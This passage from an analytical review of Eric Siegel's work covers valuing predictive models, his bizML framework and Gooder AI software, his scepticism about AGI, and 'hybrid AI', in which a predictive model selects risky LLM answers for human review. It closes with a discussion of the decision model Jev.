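The calculation assumes that a missed fraud costs the bank the full amount of the payment. If the bank recovers 20% of the money, the highest possible saving falls from $26 million to $20 million, but the best share of payments to block falls only from 2.94% to 2.62%. If instead a wrongly blocked payment costs $50 rather than $75, the highest possible saving rises to $28.6 million and the best share to 3.47%.

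On the podcast Value Driven Data Science in 2024, Siegel gave typical American costs of $500 for a missed fraud and around $100 for a wrongly blocked payment. At those figures, blocking a payment would cost less on average than allowing it once the chance of fraud passed about 17%.

Some costs are little more than opinions. In *The Quant's Dilemma*, published in Machine Learning Times, Siegel imagines a social media company that uses a model to choose which of 200,000 posts its staff should check for misinformation. Each check costs $4, and the company assumes that each piece of misinformation it misses costs $10. After some bad press, a nervous executive raises this to $30. The most profitable plan is then to check 74% of the posts, or 148,000, at a cost of $592,000. Siegel admits that the $30 was based on the executive's gut feeling. He adds that somebody also has to decide how much worse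 it is to miss a heart attack than to raise a false alarm, and says he is glad it isn't him.

Siegel proposes letting people vary the assumptions and see how the estimate changes. If the plan still looks good across the plausible range, the company can go ahead. If the estimate changes drastically, the company should first narrow the range, for example by running a small experiment to see how many customers a discount would keep. He makes this argument at more length in *You Must Address These 4 Concerns To Deploy Predictive AI* (Machine Learning Times, 2026).

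This is a good answer for the bank, which can measure most of its costs. It is less helpful for misinformation or medical diagnosis, where varying the number shows how much it matters but not what it should be. Siegel also recommends valuation to persuade managers to approve a model, and says it usually improves their opinion of the model. A data scientist who wants approval has reason to choose generous assumptions, so a company should also compare the forecast with actual earnings after launch. Siegel supports monitoring a model's value after deployment, but thinks most projects never reach deployment because they wait until then to measure value.

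### Gooder AI

Siegel's company, Gooder AI, sells software for making these estimates. His remarks in a 2024 Deloitte interview, *Ignite your AI curiosity with Eric Siegel, PhD*, suggest that he cofounded it in about 2023. A data scientist gives the software a table of test cases with the model's scores, the true outcomes and any other facts that affect the value, such as the size of each payment. The software then draws a curve of profit or savings, and users move sliders to change the costs or the cut-off. It doesn't train models or need access to them.

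In mid-2024, Siegel described the company as a very small startup with a couple of pilot projects, one on debt collection and one for a nonprofit. He said the first users found the software very valuable, but he did not yet have results on whether it helped more models reach deployment. By May 2026 he was demonstrating it at his own conference as the first product in "a new category of software", according to Machine Learning Week's *Profit, Not AUC! Using Gooder AI to Maximize Predictive AI's Value* (2026). The session's description gives no customer results, and there appear to be no independent results. Siegel's articles on valuation may still be right, but they also promote a product he sells.

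### Is bizML new, and does it work?

The best-known earlier procedure is CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, from the 1990s. It also has six stages, starting with the business's goals and how to judge success and ending with deployment. Siegel said on the podcast that he wanted bizML to replace it. He complains mainly that its creators wrote it in technical language and marketed it badly, so hardly anyone in business has heard of it. He also considers it too general, because it covers many kinds of data analysis.

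The differences in content are modest. Siegel treats the deployment plan, the exact prediction and the measures of success as separate steps, and expects managers to take part in all six steps. He acknowledges that experienced data scientists already know the central ideas. He mainly contributes an explanation of them for managers, which is useful if he is right that managers' lack of understanding stops most projects.

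No published study seems to compare projects that used bizML with similar ones that didn't. The surveys show that many models go unused, and the UPS example shows that a company can overcome staff resistance, but neither shows that following the six steps makes success more likely. Siegel's explanation is also hard to disprove, because when a company abandons a model that is too difficult to connect to its systems, he counts that as a failure of planning too.

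Siegel designed bizML for predictive AI, including uplift modeling, and says that generative AI needs its own version. In the book's conclusion, he says companies should keep race and other protected characteristics out of their models' decisions and make sure that harmful errors don't fall more often on one group than another. He also supports a right to an explanation, at least in the public sector, which would partly answer the complaint by Wang and colleagues that people can't contest predictions about them. But a company could complete all six steps of bizML without meeting any of these standards.

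Reviewers mostly liked the book. The longest review, *Machine Learning Deployments Need to "Change"* (INFORMS, 2024), is by Vijay Mehrotra, who teaches analytics to MBA students. He praised Siegel for focusing on deployment and for teaching managers the basics of probability. He had often seen models that predicted at the wrong level of detail, such as monthly forecasts for decisions that staff make every day or hour. He found many of the book's ideas familiar and named a 2015 talk by George Roumeliotis and a 2019 book by James Taylor as forerunners.

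Mehrotra mainly criticized Siegel for still giving machine learning too much of the credit. He pointed to the UPS story, in which Siegel focuses on predicting packages and says relatively little about ORION. UPS's savings figures support Mehrotra's criticism.

LaRock (2024), in *Book Review*, was more enthusiastic, rating the book "15/10" and recommending that companies buy copies for everyone involved in a project. He particularly liked how easy it was for business readers to follow, but he misstated the six steps as "define, measure, act, learn, iterate, and deploy".

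## The argument that AGI is hype

Siegel blames some failed projects on the word "AI" itself. He made the case in a 2023 article for *Harvard Business Review*, also available as Machine Learning Times' *The AI Hype Cycle Is Distracting Companies*. It depends on the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software capable of any intellectual task that humans can do. The argument goes like this:

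1. "AI" has no firm meaning unless it means AGI.
2. Engineers need a goal they can measure, or they can't tell whether they are getting closer to it.
3. AGI is measurable in principle. Developers could test a system on a million tasks, from complicated e-mail requests to running a Fortune 500 company at a profit.
4. AGI is also remote, and "nobody knows if and when it could be achieved".
5. A company that calls ordinary machine learning "AI" therefore makes buyers think of AGI. They expect too much and lose sight of the operation that the model was supposed to improve.

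Siegel concludes that the label sinks projects, and that people should call machine learning by its own name.

Siegel spends most of the article arguing that "AI" has no firm meaning. He finds the definition "intelligence demonstrated by machines" circular. The Turing test, which asks whether people can tell a computer from a human in conversation, depends on how easily a computer can fool them, and that changes as people learn to spot the tricks. Others define AI as software that does what used to require a human, but people stop calling a task intelligent once a computer can do it, as happened with chess.

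These examples show that buyers learn very little about a product from the label "AI", but not that the field lacks measurable goals. Researchers can measure how well a program translates or plays chess without agreeing on what intelligence is. Siegel claims that the label makes projects fail, but he offers no comparison between projects sold as "AI" and similar ones sold as "machine learning". The deployment surveys measured how many models go unused, not whether the name contributed. Siegel hasn't followed his own advice. His next book was *The AI Playbook*, his company is Gooder AI, and he now usually says "predictive AI".

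He also expected the hype to end badly. The article quotes the data scientist Usama Fayyad, who told Siegel's conference in June 2022 that a third "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, would come within five years. ChatGPT appeared five months later, and Siegel's articles from 2026 describe heavy investment in generative AI, including one new company that raised $1 billion in its first funding round. A crash could still come before Fayyad's deadline of June 2027, but there was little sign of one by December 2026.

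### From "nobody knows" to "infeasible"

By his account, Siegel's doubts about AGI go back to 1991, when he realised, just before starting his doctorate, that human skills are quite specialised because evolution shaped them for a particular environment. He later taught an online course on what he calls the Great AI Myth, eight months before Erik Larson published *The Myth of AI* (2021), which makes a similar argument.

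*The Great AI Myth* (Machine Learning Times, 2024) blames belief in AGI on three fallacies. One is that a single invention could solve all the world's problems, so nobody would need to work on them separately. Another is that AGI must be plausible because other science fiction has come true. Siegel's iPhone reminds him of *Star Trek*, but he doesn't expect teleportation. The most important is that every improvement in machine learning is a step along a single scale of intelligence that leads to human level and beyond.

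The last point is strong when applied to older kinds of machine learning. A bank can improve its fraud model for years without getting any closer to software that could run the bank. The point is weaker when applied to LLMs, because a new version often improves at writing, programming and answering questions together. This is evidence that their abilities are broadening, though it doesn't prove that the improvement will continue to human level.

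Siegel acknowledges that many experts disagree with him, citing a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the chance of AGI by 2047 at 50%. He calls the promise of AGI within decades "as dubious as it is unfounded". But Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers also saw company leaders' claims about imminent human-level AI as marketing spin. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says OpenAI and other companies revived the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. The companies' interest in these claims is a good reason to check them, but doesn't make them false.

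Siegel has written little about whether AI could threaten human survival. In the 2024 essay, he says that the belief in a single scale of intelligence underlies both the promises of greatness and "the warnings of a robopocalypse". In the podcast episode *The Doomer's Error*, Gloukhova and Siegel (2026) link "AI doomerism" to the belief that AGI will soon arrive, and endorse Arvind Narayanan's argument that machines face some of the same limits as people when tackling real-world problems. This answers only the warnings that depend on AGI being close, because a system could do great harm without matching humans at everything.

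Narayanan is also an awkward ally for Siegel, because he and Sayash Kapoor are much more positive about generative AI than about predictive AI, which Siegel promotes. Collins finds their critique of business practice excellent but their case against existential risk weaker.

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an LLM that competed with the best American ones and needed far less computing power. Share prices fell. In *Panic Over DeepSeek Exposes AI's Weak Foundation On Hype*, published in Machine Learning Times, Siegel argued that the panic rested on the false premise that LLMs are the "Holy Grail". He said he had never expected to see anything like LLMs in his lifetime, but he put the burden of proof on anyone who says AGI is near. He argued that passing the bar exam is weak evidence because the exam was designed to test humans, and a good score may not indicate much about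 a machine's other abilities.

He also suggested a better kind of evidence. If proving AGI would take a million varied tasks, success on a representative 10,000 might show progress towards it. This is one of the most useful ideas in his writing on AGI, because both sides could use it to measure progress.

By 2026 Siegel was mainly attacking definitions of AGI. The venture capital firm Sequoia had projected that AGI would arrive that year, and defined it as "the ability to figure things out". In Machine Learning Times' *Incoherent AGI Hype Spurs An Industrywide Pivot To Hybrid AI*, Siegel objects that this is another way of saying "capable of reasoning", an old and circular definition of AI. He thinks people are moving to vaguer definitions because full autonomy is turning out to be so hard. He is right that a forecast using Sequoia's definition conveys very little, since almost any capable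 chatbot could satisfy it.

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv proposed a different goal in their 2026 paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want AI that can learn to outperform humans at any important task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. It would specialise in one task at a time, so separate systems would handle protein folding and laundry.

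Siegel calls the paper "a net positive" in the Machine Learning Times article *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. He likes the word "adaptable" because developers can measure how quickly a system gets good at a new task. But he thinks "superhuman" and "intelligence" keep some of AGI's science-fiction appeal, which helps companies such as LeCun's new startup raise money.

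His support for the new goal is a little surprising, because the goal is in some ways more ambitious than AGI. A technology that could learn to beat people at any important task would transform most work, even if each copy did only one job.

The headline of that article, which describes AGI as infeasible, is also hard to reconcile with what Siegel wrote in 2023, that nobody knows whether AGI can be achieved. The word "infeasible" appears only in the headline, and in the text he calls AGI a "hazy, overzealous goal". He may mean only that no company can sensibly plan a project around AGI today, which would fit with the 2023 article. But in late 2025 he had already written that we are not approaching AGI, which is a stronger claim than saying nobody knows.

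Siegel's statements also conflict on whether AGI is a coherent concept. In 2024 he called it "unambiguous yet quixotic", but in 2026 he wrote of its "intrinsic incoherence". Other people's poor definitions of AGI don't make his own incoherent. His earlier position, that AGI is a clear goal at an unknown distance, is easier to defend.

### What AI could do by late 2026

In *Hybrid AI Emerges To Tame LLMs* (Machine Learning Times, May 2026), Siegel supports his doubts about AI agents by citing a test by the startup Mercor, in which the best system, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded at only 24% of the tasks. An agent is an LLM-based system that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps. One task in the test was to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using a share price from one financial model and earnings from another document.

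That score no longer reflects what agents can do. By November 2026 Google had moved on to Gemini 4, and agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

AI has also improved quickly at forecasting. Brown (2026) notes in *Data Looks Backward* that AI models have probably caught up with the best human forecasters on a public benchmark. That result doesn't show how well the same models would predict which of a bank's customers will leave.

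This evidence doesn't settle whether AGI is near, because nobody seems to have run anything like Siegel's test of 10,000 representative tasks, and success at programming and forecasting covers a small part of what people do. But it makes it harder to call the claim baseless, as he did in early 2025. A forecast with a date and a clear definition of AGI can also turn out wrong, although he said then that the claim "could never be proven false".

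The progress of LLMs also exposes a gap in his reasoning. A vague definition makes it hard to say when a goal has been reached, but it doesn't show that a capability is out of reach. An employer can see that an agent has finished a day's programming without deciding whether the agent is intelligent. Siegel wrote in 2023 that "if you can't define it, you can't build it", but LLMs are a good counterexample. Their developers trained them to predict text, which is easy to measure, and the models gained abilities that nobody had specified in advance, which Siegel himself calls "unforeseen capabilities".

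### Hybrid AI

Siegel proposes having people check the LLM outputs that are most likely to be wrong, rather than waiting for AGI. He calls this hybrid AI because a predictive model selects those outputs.

Suppose a company's LLM answers 10,000 customer questions and gets 500 wrong. A predictive model estimates the probability that each answer is wrong, and employees check the riskiest 1,500 before customers see them. They correct 400 errors. The other 8,500 answers go out unchecked, and 100 of them, about 1.2%, are wrong.

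If the employees had checked 1,500 answers at random, they would have found only about 75 errors, and 5% of the unchecked answers would still be wrong. At two minutes per answer, checking the riskiest 1,500 takes 50 hours, while checking all 10,000 would take 333.

Siegel used similar numbers in *How Predictive AI Will Solve GenAI's Deadly Reliability Problem* (Machine Learning Times), where checking 15% of cases cuts the errors that reach customers from 5% to 1%. These figures are hypothetical too, and the result depends on how well the predictive model ranks the answers. If the employees in the example caught only 200 errors, 3.5% of the unchecked answers would be wrong. The model also has to learn from past answers that people have marked right or wrong, so it may miss new kinds of mistakes.

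Siegel says an error rate of 5% or even less can make a fully autonomous system unusable. That is true for some jobs, such as handling insurance claims, but employees make mistakes too. His own approach to valuing models suggests a better test, which is to compare what the errors cost with what the system saves.

His main real-world example is Twilio, a communications company whose AI assistant, Isa, handles customer support and sales. He describes it most fully in *Our Last Hope Before The AI Bubble Detonates*, in Machine Learning Times. Twilio has built a list of guardrails, which are checks for particular kinds of mistake. If Isa is about to give a wrong price, invent a web address or promise to "check with my legal team", a guardrail puts the conversation on hold until a person clears it or steps in. Twilio's staff also oversee the addition of new guardrails as they discover new mistakes.

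Siegel gives no figures for how many conversations Isa holds, how many mistakes get through, or how much the reviewers cost. It is also unclear how much of the system is predictive AI. He says a reliability layer, his term for the checks around an LLM, can start as just a second LLM that reviews the first one's output. The example therefore supports having people check risky outputs more clearly than it supports using a separate predictive model to choose which outputs they check.

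NextGen Healthcare fits the method more closely. An LLM-based system fills in insurance claims, a predictive model estimates the chance that the insurer will deny each one, and a person reviews the riskiest before they are submitted. Siegel also lists Instacart, which predicts the replacement a customer will accept when a product is out of stock. As he describes it, this involves no LLM, so it is ordinary predictive AI.

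In early 2025 Siegel wrote that he hadn't yet seen much movement towards this use of predictive AI. A year later he described an "industrywide pivot". His main evidence was that companies such as Netflix, Amazon, JPMorgan and Microsoft would speak about hybrid AI at his conference. But he had made hybrid AI the conference's theme, so the programme would naturally attract companies working on it.

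He also has a financial interest. He partly owns the conference series and receives an honorarium for chairing it, as he disclosed in Machine Learning Times' *Predictive AI Thrives, Despite GenAI Stealing The Spotlight*. Gooder AI sells software for valuing predictive models. Twilio has a speaker page for him on one of its event sites. The basic idea is still sensible, and banks have long used it to decide which payments their fraud investigators should review.

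### Jev

On September 16, 2026, Daws (2026) reported in *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic* that TypeSafe, a company founded by one of ChatGPT's inventors, had launched a model called Jev. The model does not fit neatly into either of Siegel's two categories.

*When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a user gives a "decision model" like Jev a situation and a set of options, and it returns one of the options or a probability for each instead of writing an answer. For example, a shop could give Jev a customer's e-mail and ask whether the customer wants a refund, a repair or an apology. If the probability of "refund" is above 90%, the shop's software could start the refund, and otherwise pass the e-mail to an employee. By mid-October, Jev had at least four newer rivals, including one from Microsoft.

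HP needed two years of staff records before it could predict who would quit, but Jev can make a judgement without that kind of preparation. In *Jev*, the web developer argyleink (2026) called Jev "a fast path to machine learning" for work that used to need a lot of data and a custom model.

In *The rise and fall of Jev hype*, Ewerlöf (2026) describes Jev as a general-purpose classifier that can't reason or process images, and says it is less useful because it isn't trained for specific tasks. He thinks the hype about Jev was already over after a month, although decision models in general were on the rise.

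Siegel sees Jev as a victory for his side. His first *Forbes* article on it, listed in Machine Learning Times, is headlined "Jev Fever: Predictive AI Is Superhot Again". A second article, "Jev AI Will Make You Money – But Exactly How Much?", discusses his usual question of what a model is worth.

Siegel is right, by his own definition, to count Jev as predictive AI. He told Deloitte that the difference between the two kinds of AI is "not so much the technology, but it's how it's used", and Jev gives probabilities that a business can act on. He had also written in early 2025 that generative AI could act as a predictive model.

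However, Jev weakens the practical contrast between generative and predictive AI. In *2 More Ways To Hybridize Predictive AI And Generative AI* (Machine Learning Times), Siegel described generative AI as expensive and often unreliable, and predictive AI as hard to use. Jev is predictive AI that people can use almost as easily as a chatbot. It also uses one general model for work that would once have needed many specialised ones, which is in tension with his case for specialisation. But if Ewerlöf is right about the drawbacks of skipping task-specific training, companies will still want specialised models for their most valuable predictions.

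Jev could also make hybrid AI cheaper by estimating which of an LLM's answers need checking. A company would first have to test Jev's probabilities against cases with known outcomes. Suppose the bank from Siegel's fraud example blocked payments that Jev gave a 40% chance of being fraudulent, but only 20% of them were. Each blocked payment would save the bank about $25 on average but cost it $60 in lost business from annoyed customers.
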